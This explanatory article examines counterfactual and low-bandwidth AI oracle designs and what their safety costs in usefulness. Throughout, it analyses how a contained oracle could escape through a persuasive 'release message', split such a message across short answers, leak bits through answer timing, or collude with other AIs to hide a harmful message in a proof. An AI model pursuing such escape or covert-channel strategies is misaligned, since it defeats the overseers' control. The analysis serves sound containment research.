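# Restricted AI Oracles: What Their Safety Costs in Usefulness, and Whether They Would Be Outcompeted

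## What are restricted oracles, and why restrict them?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. It has no robot body, bank account or internet connection to act through, and people decide what to do with its answers. An agent, by contrast, takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. An agent with a slightly wrong goal can do damage directly, whereas an oracle with the same goal has to work through a person. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviewed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous".

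The danger of an oracle lies in its answers. People consult it to decide how to act, so every answer affects the world, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) points out. If the oracle has any goal of its own, it can pursue that goal through its answers. Even a goal as innocent as long-run accuracy could cause trouble, because the oracle could become more accurate by giving answers that make the world more predictable.

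Between 2016 and 2020, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 analysis, worked with others on two kinds of oracle meant to block this route. A counterfactual oracle earns reward only when no human sees its answer. A low-bandwidth oracle must pick its answer from a short list fixed in advance. Both can handle far fewer questions than an ordinary oracle, and critics have long suspected that such restricted systems would lose out to less restricted ones.

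### Answers that make themselves true

A self-confirming prediction comes true because people read it and react. Machine-learning researchers study the wider phenomenon as "performative prediction". The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term for both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how much money and effort go into the company. Suppose that 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if the oracle announced it, though 80% only precariously. The question doesn't determine which of these numbers the oracle should give.

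Grading the oracle on accuracy doesn't settle which self-confirming answer it gives either. Suppose the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability of success and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A self-confirming answer p then has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at 90%. This rules out 80% but leaves 10% and 90% tied, so the company's chance of success depends on whatever quirk of the machine breaks the tie.

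Armstrong gives the example of a donor who has already written a cheque for £1,000,000 and could give up to £2,000,000. The donor asks for a prediction of the gift, then writes a new cheque for one pound more than the prediction, up to the maximum. The only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. If the donor subtracts a pound instead, the only accurate prediction is zero. The original cheque doesn't affect the answer in either case. Real donors don't behave like this, and Armstrong grants that for most everyday questions the prediction probably changes the outcome little. The worrying cases are forecasts that prompt a new course of action. If an oracle forecasts zero profit next year for a company with steady profits, the company may well give up and close, which would make the forecast correct.

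### The release model

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, who set out the two restricted designs, start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that the oracle always produces the output with the highest expected reward, and that at least one possible output would lead to the oracle's release if a person read it. That output might work by persuasion, trickery or some means nobody has thought of. Once released, the oracle could collect far more reward than it would get from honest answers.

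An ordinary oracle fails under these assumptions, whatever question it is asked. If a perfect answer earns 1 and release earns 1,000, a message with a 1% chance of securing release has an expected reward of 10, ten times that of a perfect answer. The model doesn't estimate how likely such a message is to exist, or how capable a system would have to be to find it. It is useful as a stress test, because a design that is safe with this oracle should also be safe with a less dangerous one.

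A release requires a message and someone to read it. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that no one reads, and the low-bandwidth oracle can give only answers too limited to convey such a message.

### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual design depends on erasure, a random event in which the machinery hides the oracle's answer from people and sends it to an automatic grader. One run goes as follows.

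1. A person asks about some quantity F that will be measurable later, such as a company's share price in a week's time.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. A random device triggers erasure with a small probability ε, the erasure probability. The oracle has no way to foresee the draw.
4. If erasure happens, no person sees o. The machinery stores it until the ground truth (the real value of F) arrives. The grader then compares the two and issues the reward, and the oracle shuts down.
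5. If erasure does not happen, the reward is zero and the oracle shuts down. Only then does the person read the answer.

In a forum post, Armstrong described the device as a randomised scrubber that would almost never trigger, so people would nearly always get a usable answer. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, translates the scheme into machine-learning terms, where an erasure marks a run as a training run.

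The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule, a reward formula under which a forecaster does best by reporting its true expectation. The idea comes from statistics. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by issuing the forecast they actually believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. For a single number the usual choice is squared error with a minus sign in front:

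S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

A few lines of algebra show which answer this favours. Unerased runs contribute nothing, so the expected reward is −ε times the average squared error in erased runs. That average splits into two parts:

expected reward = −ε × [ Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)² ]

Here E(F | E) is the expected value of F given erasure (the outer E means "expected value", the inner one the erasure event), and Var(F | E) measures how widely F varies around that value. When nobody reads the answer, it can't affect F, so it changes neither quantity. Armstrong (2019) states the exact condition in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, which is that given erasure, the probability of each outcome doesn't depend on what the oracle predicted. The oracle therefore controls only the final squared term, which is zero when o = E(F | E), so its best answer is the expected outcome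 if nobody reads the answer. Because ε multiplies the whole expression, making erasure rarer shrinks the reward without changing the best answer.

For an ordinary oracle, the same calculation gives a different result because people read its answer. Both the average outcome and the spread around it depend on o, so the oracle can raise its score by giving answers that push the world towards something easy to forecast. Erasure removes that incentive. The oracle also gains nothing from a release message, because in an unerased run the reward is zero whatever it produced, and in an erased run the message is a bad forecast that nobody reads. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a causal diagram, in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world.

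Such an answer is also easier to interpret than a self-confirming one. It describes what would have happened, in Armstrong's words, "had we not seen" the prediction. The founder would get one number, her company's chance of success in a world where neither she nor her investors had read a forecast. Heitzig objects that this is the wrong world to describe, because the founder knew when she asked that she would read the answer. How much that matters depends on the question. Reading a forecast doesn't change tomorrow's rainfall, but a startup raising money could be in a very different position once its investors have seen a number.

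### The low-bandwidth oracle

A low-bandwidth oracle must choose each answer from a list, L, that people wrote beforehand. People read every answer, so the design does not use erasure. If L has n entries, an answer carries at most log₂ n bits of information. A list of 1,024 entries allows 10 bits, roughly the information in two letters, which is too little for a persuasive argument or working code. The design's safety depends on L containing no release message, and the people who write the list can inspect each entry before the oracle sees any of them.

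Armstrong's example is a funder choosing among many AI safety projects. L is the list of teams, and the oracle names one, team A. The funder picks another team, B, at random, and rewards the oracle if A has done better than B after a year.

The answer can still be self-confirming, because people act on it. Being named by the oracle might help team A by attracting staff or other donors. A list running from 10% to 90% in steps of ten would leave the founder no better off than before, because both tied answers are on it. Armstrong accepts this. The list still limits the harm, because the worst the oracle can do is choose the worst entry that people were willing to write down.

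### One episode at a time

Both designs also need short episodes. Each episode consists of one question, one answer and one reward, and the oracle has nothing to gain after it ends.

A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the work with O'Rorke, described how a counterfactual oracle could escape if it valued reward from after the current episode. It could answer every question with the release message. Because erasure is rare, somebody would soon read the message and the oracle would get out. It would earn nothing in that run, but it could collect unlimited reward afterwards. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic, so when a person is going to read the answer, the episode ends before they do and nothing that happens later counts. The commenter asked whether this assumed that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that the designers write the reward,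 so they can define it to stop at the end of the episode and can train the system on the same terms. Whether training reliably produces a system that pursues only that reward is a separate and harder question.

A low-bandwidth oracle could send a dangerous message in pieces over many short answers. Ten choices from a list of 1,024 carry 100 bits in total, and an oracle that would gain from being released next month might use them this way. If it seeks only its reward for the current answer, it gains nothing by sending the first piece.

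The rule also applies to the person asking. After an erasure, she has no answer and will be tempted to ask again. But if she reads the second answer and acts on it, the grader will compare the first answer with a world that an oracle has influenced. Another commenter suggested having the oracle assume that all its later answers would go unread too. Armstrong pointed out that with n questions, the oracle would then be describing a world of probability εⁿ. If ε is 1/100 and there are three questions, that probability is one in a million, and the questioner in that world would be very frustrated. Her odd behaviour would affect every answer. Armstrong preferred to make ε smaller and forbid asking again.

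### From the first draft to the question contest

On 20 July 2016, Armstrong posted a first draft, *Three Oracle designs*, which presented a Counterfactually Unread Agent, a Verified Selective Agent and a Virtual-world Time-bounded Agent. He reported that the virtual-world design, unlike the other two, was not robust to slight imperfections in implementation. His 2017 paper with O'Rorke, revised into 2018, kept the Counterfactually Unread Agent under the name "counterfactual oracle" and also presented the low-bandwidth oracle.

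By then the open problem was what to ask an oracle. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would be safe and useful, and he announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020). More recently, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor so that it never acquires a stake in outcomes, whereas earlier work tried to contain a finished superintelligence that might already have one.

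Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), the post that opened the competition, acknowledges that the safety of both designs "comes at a price". People can't ask whatever they like or have a long discussion with the oracle to clarify terms. A counterfactual oracle's answer may also mean little to them, since it concerns a world they don't live in. Armstrong still expected the two designs to do a surprising amount of good work.

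Three restrictions make these oracles less useful. Because of erasure, a counterfactual oracle earns reward, and so learns, only from answers that nobody gets to use. Because its answers must be short, a low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list, so it can't offer anything that people didn't think to include. Both designs also depend on later grading, so a question is usable only if its true answer becomes available before the episode ends, in a form that a person or an automated system can score.

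## What does it cost to train only on answers nobody reads?

The erasure rule has three drawbacks for people who use a counterfactual oracle. The oracle gets feedback on only a small share of its answers. Somebody has to find the correct answer for each of those, which can be expensive. And the oracle's forecasts can be wrong for the people who read them.

### How many questions it takes

If each question has probability ε of erasure, collecting N graded answers takes about N/ε questions. At ε = 1%, an oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 grades. An office that asks ten questions a day would take 27 years to ask that many, while a public service that receives a million a day would need less than three hours. These numbers, like the prices below, are illustrative.

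Luck matters most at the start. If each answer has a 1% chance of being graded, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 will be, in which case people will have read 100 answers from an oracle that has had no feedback.

Rarer erasure might seem to make the scheme cheaper. It doesn't if the oracle needs a fixed number of grades. Suppose that finding out the truth costs £500 a time and the oracle needs 1,000 grades:

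| Erasure probability | Questions needed | Answers people can read | Answers lost | Grading bill | Bill per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | £500,000 | £50 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 | £500,000 | £5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 1,000 | £500,000 | £0.50 |

For a given amount of learning, the total bill and the number of lost answers are the same whatever the value of ε. A smaller ε spreads the bill over more questions, but people also read far more answers before the oracle has learned that amount. This suits someone who already has a million questions, but not someone who would have to invent questions to get enough graded answers.

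How much this matters depends on what the oracle needs the erasures for. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a superintelligence that can already forecast and needs only a reason to do it honestly. In theory, a one-in-a-million chance of being graded would be enough, because the best answer doesn't depend on how likely a grade is. But a system that learns to forecast from its grades has to actually receive them.

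The same paper has a way to get more out of each erasure. The oracle answers m questions at once, and a single draw decides whether the whole batch goes to the grader:

R = I_E × [S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)]

Batching reduces waiting time, but the share of answers that get a grade is still ε. Each erasure ties up the oracle until the correct answer is known. If that takes a week and the runs go one after another, 1,000 erasures mean about 19 years of waiting. With 100 questions to a batch, ten erasures produce the same number of graded answers after ten weeks of waiting. But the asker then loses 100 answers with each erasure. Share prices from the same week also tend to rise and fall together, so the oracle learns less from a hundred of them than it would from prices from a hundred different weeks.

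A single grade can also cover an answer with two parts. Armstrong and O'Rourke have the oracle name the most likely outcome and its probability, o. In the simplest version of their rule, the oracle scores 2o − o² if that outcome happens and −o² if it doesn't. An oracle that reports probabilities honestly scores 0.49 on average when it names an outcome with a 70% chance, and 0.04 when it names one with a 20% chance. So it does best to name the most likely outcome and give its true probability.

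### Paying for the truth

Share prices are published whether or not anyone asks an oracle to predict them, but for some questions somebody has to produce the ground truth. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if, whenever the answer is erased, people test the treatment and give the grader the result. The asker therefore has to commit to a trial before she knows whether the answer will be erased. If it is, she has to run the trial without the forecast that might have shown it was pointless.

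If a trial costs £1 million and ε is 1%, the expected cost is £10,000 a question, much less than the cost of testing every treatment. But a thousand grades would still cost £1 billion, paid £1 million at a time. One forum commenter suggested buying insurance against erasure, which would replace these occasional bills with a steady premium. The insurer would still need to charge at least £10,000 a question to break even.

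Skimping on the rare trials would make every answer worse, including the ones people read, because the oracle does best by predicting whatever the grader will record. If a clinic replaces the full trial with a quick look at a dozen patients, the oracle learns to predict the result of the quick look. The temptation to do this is strong, because the trial is due exactly when the asker has paid and received nothing.

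### What to do with the ungraded runs

At ε = 1%, 99 runs in 100 end with a reward of zero, whatever the oracle answered. In an online discussion of the design, one critic argued that if ε were small enough, these zeros might not only slow learning but keep the oracle from ever learning the right thing, because in its record of questions, answers and rewards, nearly all the answers, good and bad, would have earned the same reward.

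Under the squared-error rule, a perfect forecast earns zero and every other forecast earns less, so an unerased run, which always earns zero, gets the same score as a perfect forecast. Over enough runs this does no harm, because every answer receives these automatic zeros at the same rate and the better answer still scores higher on average. By the critic's account, Armstrong took roughly this view, and thought that a zero would lead to no learning or at worst to slower learning.

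"Enough runs" can be a lot, though. For example, a recurring question might have two possible answers, with squared errors of 4 and 1. A learner that ignores ungraded runs needs one graded run of each answer, which takes about 100 tries of each. A learner that counts ungraded runs as zeros has to distinguish an average reward of −0.04 from one of −0.01, even though the number of erasures each answer gets varies by chance. It needs about 750 tries of each before the gap is twice the standard error.

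Another participant asked why the oracle should learn anything from unerased runs, when training could skip the update for them. The critic agreed that this would solve the problem of misleading zeros. Armstrong and O'Rourke had done this in their own experiment, training the network only on erased runs, although the formula in their paper assigns unerased runs a reward of zero.

Skipping still leaves training slow. The critic also worried about what an untrained oracle might output. It would try answers more or less at random, people would read 99% of them, and one might happen to be a release message. If random outputs were release messages about as often as erasures occurred, the oracle could get out before it had learned much. The reply was that a random output has an infinitesimal chance of being a release message and that nothing in the training pushes the oracle towards one. That seems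 right for random strings of letters. It is less clear for a system that already writes fluent prose, though such a system must have had a good deal of training before its first erasure.

Both sides accepted the practical remedy of training the oracle, with nobody reading its output, until it forecasts usefully, and then relying on erasures to keep it up to date. If the pretrained oracle needs 50 grades instead of 1,000, then at ε = 1% it needs 5,000 questions instead of 100,000. The critic still objected that this is hardly a new design, because developers already train a system in a sandbox and then deploy it.

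Armstrong's sequence predictor is another version of the oracle that could work with fewer erasures. It has no reward function in the usual sense. It receives the whole history of past predictions and observations, with a special message marking each erasure, and predicts the next observation on the assumption that erasure happens again. It can also learn from the ungraded runs. For example, it could learn from them that a company's profits dip every January, and would need the erased runs mainly to learn how reading a prediction changes the outcome. But its forecasts then depend on its own model of how readers react, and only the rare erased runs can test that model.

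### Ordinary training with a random draw

The complaint that the design is ordinary training under another name is partly right. Dai breaks it down into three ingredients, two of which are standard. One is supervised learning, which means training on examples that come with the right answer. People may look at the question while working out that answer, but not at the oracle's output. The other is online learning, in which training never stops, so the oracle can adjust as the world changes.

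Dai warns that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly, "possibly in a malign way", while it is still adjusting. Scarce grades make that period longer. Suppose an oracle needs 200 grades to adapt after a market upheaval. With 1,000 questions a day and ε at 1%, it gets ten grades a day, so adapting takes 20 days, and people read 19,800 answers before it has adapted.

Developers don't usually choose at random which runs to train on. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues for doing so in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a post on the site Arbital. Developers normally collect and label some data, train a system on it and then deploy the system. This can go wrong if the world changes and the old data become less relevant, or if the system learns accidental patterns in the training data that don't hold in use. Under what Christiano calls counterfactual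 oversight, the system deals with each case first, and a random draw then decides whether that case becomes training data. As long as the system can't predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases people rely on, so a system that behaves well in training should also behave well in use.

Christiano also recognised that nobody can label every case of a frequent task by hand, so developers would label only a small fraction. He thought that a sophisticated learner, combining those few labels with plenty of unlabelled data, would need about as much data overall as a learner with no labels. If so, the N/ε calculation overstates the problem, because an oracle can learn most of what it needs to know about the world without grades. He also thought the full procedure was more than most purposes required, and said he would be surprised if researchers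 ever needed a cryptographic random number generator to pick their training cases. He was reassured that an almost perfectly robust option existed with tolerable overhead.

The guarantee is statistical, and a small ε weakens it against rare failures. Suppose an oracle gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000, or about ten in 100,000. At ε = 1%, there is only about a 10% chance that any of those ten is among the graded answers, so people will probably read them all.

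The guarantee also covers only the oracle's answers, not what happens after people read them. When an evaluator rates a translation, the right rating is the same whether or not a client later uses the translation. But a company's profit may change because people read a forecast of it, and in that case good behaviour on erased runs doesn't ensure that the forecast is accurate for its readers.

### Right about the wrong world

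Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small experiment to illustrate this. They invented 26 companies, numbered 1 to 26, whose investors and customers react to forecasts. If nobody sees the oracle's forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the first company makes 25 and the last makes nothing. If people do see it, the company makes 70% of that amount plus 60% of the oracle's forecast. The oracle is a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its only input is the company's identity, and it trains only on erased runs.

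For the company that would make 6 if nobody saw a forecast, a trained oracle predicts 6. When people read that forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Announcing 7.8 instead would also be wrong, because the company would then make 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. The only forecast that comes true when people read it is 10.5, the solution to p = 4.2 + 0.6p.

As training went on, the network's squared error fell to zero on erased runs but not on the forecasts people read. The size of the remaining error is calculated here from the profit rule and isn't a figure from the paper. If a company would make a profit of b when nobody reads the forecast, a perfectly trained oracle predicts b. When people do read it, the company makes 1.3b, so the forecast is off by 0.3b and the squared error is 0.09b². Across profits from 0 to 25, b² averages 212.5, so the mean squared error is 0.09 × 212.5, or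 about 19.1, and a typical miss is about 4.4. More training can't reduce this error, because the oracle already predicts the unread profit exactly, which is what it was trained to do.

The network's learning curve counts erased runs only. At ε = 1%, every 500 grades along the curve would stand for 50,000 questions.

The experiment demonstrates a mechanism but isn't evidence about real markets, because its result follows from its input percentages. With 40% and 60% in place of 70% and 60%, a forecast of 6 would leave the profit at exactly 6, and the counterfactual answer would also come true. The remaining error depends on how much the forecast changes the outcome, and it could be large for a bank that relies on its depositors' confidence.

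Sometimes people can correct for the gap themselves. They can compare each forecast they read with what happens, and in the 26-company market they would soon notice that profits are consistently 30% higher than predicted. As long as they don't show the oracle this record, its incentives don't change. But the correction works only while everyone else keeps reacting to the raw forecast, because once investors start reading the corrected number, the relationship between forecast and profits changes again.

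Armstrong suggests a more direct check, using the sequence predictor. The asker compares a forecast that assumes erasure with one that doesn't. For the company above, the two forecasts would be 6 and 10.5, and a gap that wide suggests that the outcome depends heavily on whether people read the forecast. But the second forecast is a self-confirming prediction, the kind of answer erasure was meant to avoid.

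In the 26-company market, erasure trains the oracle to predict the counterfactual world rather than the real one, which training on old records may not do. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that several different policies could fit an oracle's historical training data equally well, and the first possible difference it lists is whether they predict the real world or a counterfactual one. With erasure, an oracle that predicted 10.5 for the company above would have a squared error of 20.25 on every erased run, and training would push its prediction down towards 6.

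### Several oracles, one draw

All of this assumes that only one oracle is making forecasts. Suppose two investment firms, A and B, each run a counterfactual oracle on the same market, and each makes its own random draw. When A's draw hides its oracle's answer, people are almost certainly still reading B's. A's oracle therefore learns to forecast a world in which people have read B's forecast.

The profit rule from the experiment shows how much damage this can do. Say that ε is 1% for both firms and that the market reacts to whichever forecast it sees. Take the company with an unread profit of 6 again. When A's answer disappears, there is a 99% chance that the market has read B's forecast, b, and the company makes 4.2 + 0.6b. There is a 1% chance that B's answer has disappeared too and the company makes 6. The best answer for A's oracle is then

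a = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6b) + 0.01 × 6

B's oracle is in the same position, so both converge on a prediction of about 10.4, whereas a single oracle would have predicted 6. Although both firms followed the rules, their oracles' predictions are almost the same as the self-confirming forecast of 10.5.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's notation, the asker wants E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when both answers go unread, but the first oracle estimates E(F | E₁), the expected outcome when its own answer goes unread. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of going unread, both go unread only once in 10,000 questions, which is too rare to be practical. The oracles need to share a single random draw, so that their answers always go unread together. This still happens 1% of the time, and both oracles learn to predict 6. One owner with several oracles can easily arrange a shared draw, for example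 by batching questions. Rival firms would have to agree on a common source of random numbers and go without their forecasts at the same moments.

The ban on asking again after an erasure protects a single owner from the same problem. Suppose the asker ignores the ban and turns to a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is erased, but stops there. The second oracle predicts 6, people nearly always read that prediction, and the company makes 7.8, so the first oracle learns to predict about 7.8. If the asker instead keeps asking until an answer isn't erased, somebody always reads one. The oracles then have no case to predict in which every answer goes unread, and their best forecast rises to 10.5.

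This problem doesn't affect every question. If a student will pass an exam unless somebody tells her she will fail, both the first and the second oracle predict a pass, and she passes. But to know which questions are safe to repeat, the asker needs to know how readers will react to the answers, and often she won't.

Defining the unread world differently doesn't help. An oracle could instead predict what would happen if it had never existed, but in that world people with an important question might well build another oracle and ask that one. The second oracle, answering on the same terms, would assume a third, and so on until the answers settled on a self-consistent number, which is the original problem. Erasure at least actually happens now and then, so the grader can check forecasts when it does. The ban on asking again therefore has to stay, and at ε = 1% the asker has to accept that one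 question in a hundred, possibly an urgent one, will get no answer.

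## What is lost when an oracle may give only short answers?

With a low-bandwidth oracle, people lose no answers to erasure, but every answer has to be short. Since a list of m entries carries at most log₂ m bits, where one bit is a single yes or no, a cap of 5 bits allows 2⁵ = 32 options. Each extra bit doubles the list. Some requests fit under such a cap much better than others:

| What the asker wants | Possible answers | Bits | 5-bit answers needed |
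|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The best of 32 teams | 32 | 5 | 1 |
| A probability to the nearest 1% | 101 | 6.7 | 2 |
| The best of a million projects | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4 |
| One square kilometre of the Earth's surface | 510 million | 28.9 | 6 |
| A full ranking of 32 teams | 2.6 × 10³⁵ | 117.7 | 24 |
| A text of 10,000 bits | 2 to the power 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

An oracle can give the top of a ranking in few bits because the asker does without the rest. Picking one of the million AI safety projects Armstrong imagined in *Contest* takes only about 20 bits. A location is also short, and can be very valuable to someone able to go and look. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagines a genie whose answers are limited to 1,000 characters and can only point to evidence that any competent person could check. His wish list includes the locations of the wreck of Malaysia Airlines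 Flight 370 and of any intact dinosaur DNA.

Proofs, designs and explanations don't fit in a short answer. The oracle can pick the best of 32 finished bridge designs, but people have to produce those designs first. It can also pick the most promising of 32 approaches to proving a theorem, but people still have to work out the proof.

A short answer also comes without reasons. Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, gives the example of an oracle asked which company on a list will have the best-performing shares over the year. If r is the chosen company's final rank among n companies, the reward could be (n − r)/(n − 1), which falls evenly from 1 for first place to 0 for last, or it could be 1/r, which puts far more weight on coming first. Suppose that, of 32 companies, company A is certain to come second, while company B has a 60% chance of coming first and a 40% chance of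 coming last. Under the even rule, the expected reward is 0.97 for A and 0.60 for B, so the oracle names A. Under the steeper rule, it is 0.50 for A and 0.61 for B, so the oracle names B. In both cases the asker sees only a name and can't tell whether the choice is safe or risky.

The cap limits only the oracle's answers, so people can tell it as much as they like. Armstrong thought a skilled oracle might work out what an asker wanted even if she had only a vague goal and expected to recognize success when she saw it. But the oracle can't reply that her question is ambiguous unless somebody put that reply on the list, and even then it can't explain the ambiguity.

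### Long answers in short pieces

In principle, people could build a long answer out of many short ones, but this could be slow. If each answer takes a week to check, the oracle might give only one 5-bit answer a week. A 10,000-bit text would then take 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years.

An oracle that spelled out its answer from lists of 32 entries (the 26 letters, a space and five punctuation marks) would produce 2,000 characters in those 38 years, or roughly 330 words. Better-chosen lists would allow more text, because English is very predictable. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic estimate that each character of printed English carries about 1 bit, and reports a consistent figure from measuring how well a language model predicted 925 short stories. If every list offered 32 plausible ways to continue the text, each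 answer could add about five characters, and the 2,000 answers would come to perhaps 1,700 words. Later answers might add slightly more text than earlier ones. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that text keeps getting slightly easier to predict as models read further into it, out to about 10,000 characters.

People are used to much longer answers from AI. *SnowballCost* (2026) found that 99% of chatbot answers in one public dataset of ordinary conversations were no longer than 1,561 tokens (words or parts of words). Commercial services now allow single answers of 128,000 tokens or more. Zhong and colleagues measured about 3.7 bits per token in short stories. At that rate, an oracle giving 5 bits a week would need 22 years for a 1,561-token answer and about 1,800 years for one of 128,000 tokens. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage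 on the model service OpenRouter, reports that outputs almost tripled in length, mostly because models now write out more reasoning before they answer. The cap would still let an oracle reason at length, provided nobody read the reasoning.

Most of the delay comes from the assumed weekly pace. If people could check each piece in a minute, 2,000 pieces would take about 33 hours. So it matters a lot whether they have to check every piece before asking for the next.

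### Why each piece needs its own check

Short episodes normally stop an oracle from spreading a release message over several answers. Armstrong argues that this protection fails when a long answer is split into pieces and people can't grade an early piece until the later ones arrive. The reward for the early piece then depends on what happens after the later answers, so the oracle can gain by sending part of the message now and the rest later. The pieces in effect form one episode with one long answer, so the cap should apply to their total length.

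Grading each piece before asking for the next removes this incentive. If only one entry on the list is right, and only that entry earns the reward, the oracle also cannot use its choice to send a message without losing the reward.

In Armstrong's illustration, Alice faces 100 doors, with a prize behind one and traps behind the other 99. The release message is 6 bits long, so she wants to keep every answer below 32 options. She can't let an oracle name the door, because 100 options are enough to carry the message. Instead she asks one oracle for the first digit of the door number and another for the second, so each has only ten options. But Alice can't open a door until she has both digits, so neither oracle has received its reward when the second one answers. Each can use eight of its ten digits to send 3 bits, so together they can send all 6.

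A different building would make the problem safe. Suppose there are ten doors, each leading to ten more, and a painted sign behind the correct first door confirms that it is correct. Alice asks for the first door, sees the sign behind it, and gives the oracle its reward before asking for the next door. She gets the same two digits, but no oracle has a reason to send half a message.

In many useful problems, people can't check the oracle's first answer before asking the next question. Choosing among a million projects would take four rounds of 32 options, and the first round would pick out a group of about 31,250 projects. To confirm that this group contains the best project, people would need to know which project is best, and then they wouldn't need the oracle. Likewise, people looking for the missing aircraft can't confirm that they have the right part of the ocean until they find the wreck.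 They may do better to ask once and then search. If they have already narrowed the wreck's location to 100,000 square kilometres, a single 5-bit answer cuts that to 3,125, and they can check the answer by searching that area.

Mathematical proofs look more promising, because a computer can check them. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a 2010 forum post, Christiano proposed a way to get a long proof out of a hostile AI using one-bit answers. The AI gives its proof to an automatic filter, which tells people only whether the proof is valid. People ask for a proof one symbol long, then two, and so on until the AI succeeds. They then ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0 or 1, and find the remaining symbols the same way, one at a time. This takes two questions per bit, or about 20,000 questions for a proof of 10,000 bits. Christiano estimated that cleverer methods could recover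 a proof a trillion symbols long with about 80 questions. In that version, the filter releases a whole message at the end, but only after extra constraints have left just one proof that can pass.

The AI in this scheme can fake a no but not a yes, because for a yes it has to give the filter a valid proof. Commenters pointed out that a series of AIs might each pretend to fail until the questions reached a proof with a harmful message hidden inside it. The AIs might do this without communicating, if each could predict what the others would do. Christiano had argued that each AI would care more about its own reward than about anything a later AI might achieve, which is close to the assumption behind Armstrong's episodes. Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

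### Nobody knows how short is short enough

Nobody knows where to set the cap on answer length. The list of possible answers has to be too short to convey a message that would free the oracle, and Armstrong treats the length of that message as unknown. He thought it could be very short if the oracle's containment was badly built and open to hacking, or very long if the oracle had to persuade a large group of sceptical outsiders, each with a veto.

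Even 1,000 characters might be too many. One reader of Aaronson's post suggested asking the genie which text of that length would convince a particular person to do a particular thing. If such texts exist for an oracle's guards, a cap of about 1,000 bits isn't safe.

Bits are also a poor measure of how much an answer can do. Shovelain and Mckernon, in *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, discuss a counterexample in which a short password unlocks a long message. They are writing about information an AI receives, but the same point applies to information people receive from an AI. A six-digit access code takes 20 bits, as many as it takes to identify the best of a million projects. If the projects are numbered and somebody knows to try the chosen project's number as a code, the oracle could pass on the code by naming a project.

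People can't safely find the limit by experiment. As they lengthen the list of possible answers, an oracle might give good answers until the list is long enough to include the release message, and the first failed test would be a release. They therefore have to guess the limit, and the more cautious they are, the more useful work they lose. Cutting the cap from 10 bits to 5 shrinks the list from 1,024 entries to 32, but it doubles the wait for the 10,000-bit text from 19 years to 38. With yes-or-no answers, the wait is 192 years.

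Even if the true limit were generous, people would still have to read the list. At ten seconds an entry, they could inspect 1,024 entries in under three hours, but a million would take almost 2,800 hours. Some lists are easier to inspect because they follow a simple rule, like the squares on a map, but most lists of projects or plans follow no such rule.

The cap also does little to limit the information an oracle sends if it has another way to send it. If the oracle can choose the second at which it answers within a ten-minute window, it has 600 choices, which can carry more than 9 bits on top of the 5 it is allowed. Christiano's filter prevents this by always reporting after exactly ten minutes.

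### When the answer changes the ranking

Since short answers can still be self-confirming, Armstrong's test for a suitable question is whether it is "top-answer-preserving". Let R(o) be the reward for entry o, and let φ stand for the case in which the oracle gives no answer. The condition is

argmax E(R(o) | φ) = argmax E(R(o) | o)

where argmax picks the entry on the list with the highest expected reward. On the left, every entry is judged in a world where people have heard nothing. On the right, each entry is judged in a world where people have just heard the oracle name it. A question passes if the same entry comes top both times.

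Armstrong tested the low-bandwidth design on another invented market of 26 companies, this time numbered from 0 to 25. Company i makes an average profit of 23 − i if the oracle doesn't name it. Being named raises an even-numbered company's profit by 10 and lowers an odd-numbered company's profit by 10.

Suppose the list contains companies 0, 1 and 2. If the oracle doesn't name them, they make 23, 22 and 21. If it does, they make 33, 12 and 31. Company 0 makes the most either way, so the question passes. Now suppose the list contains companies 1, 2 and 3. If the oracle doesn't name them, they make 22, 21 and 20, so company 1 makes the most. If it does, they make 12, 31 and 10, so the oracle does best to name company 2. The question now fails, although its wording hasn't changed.

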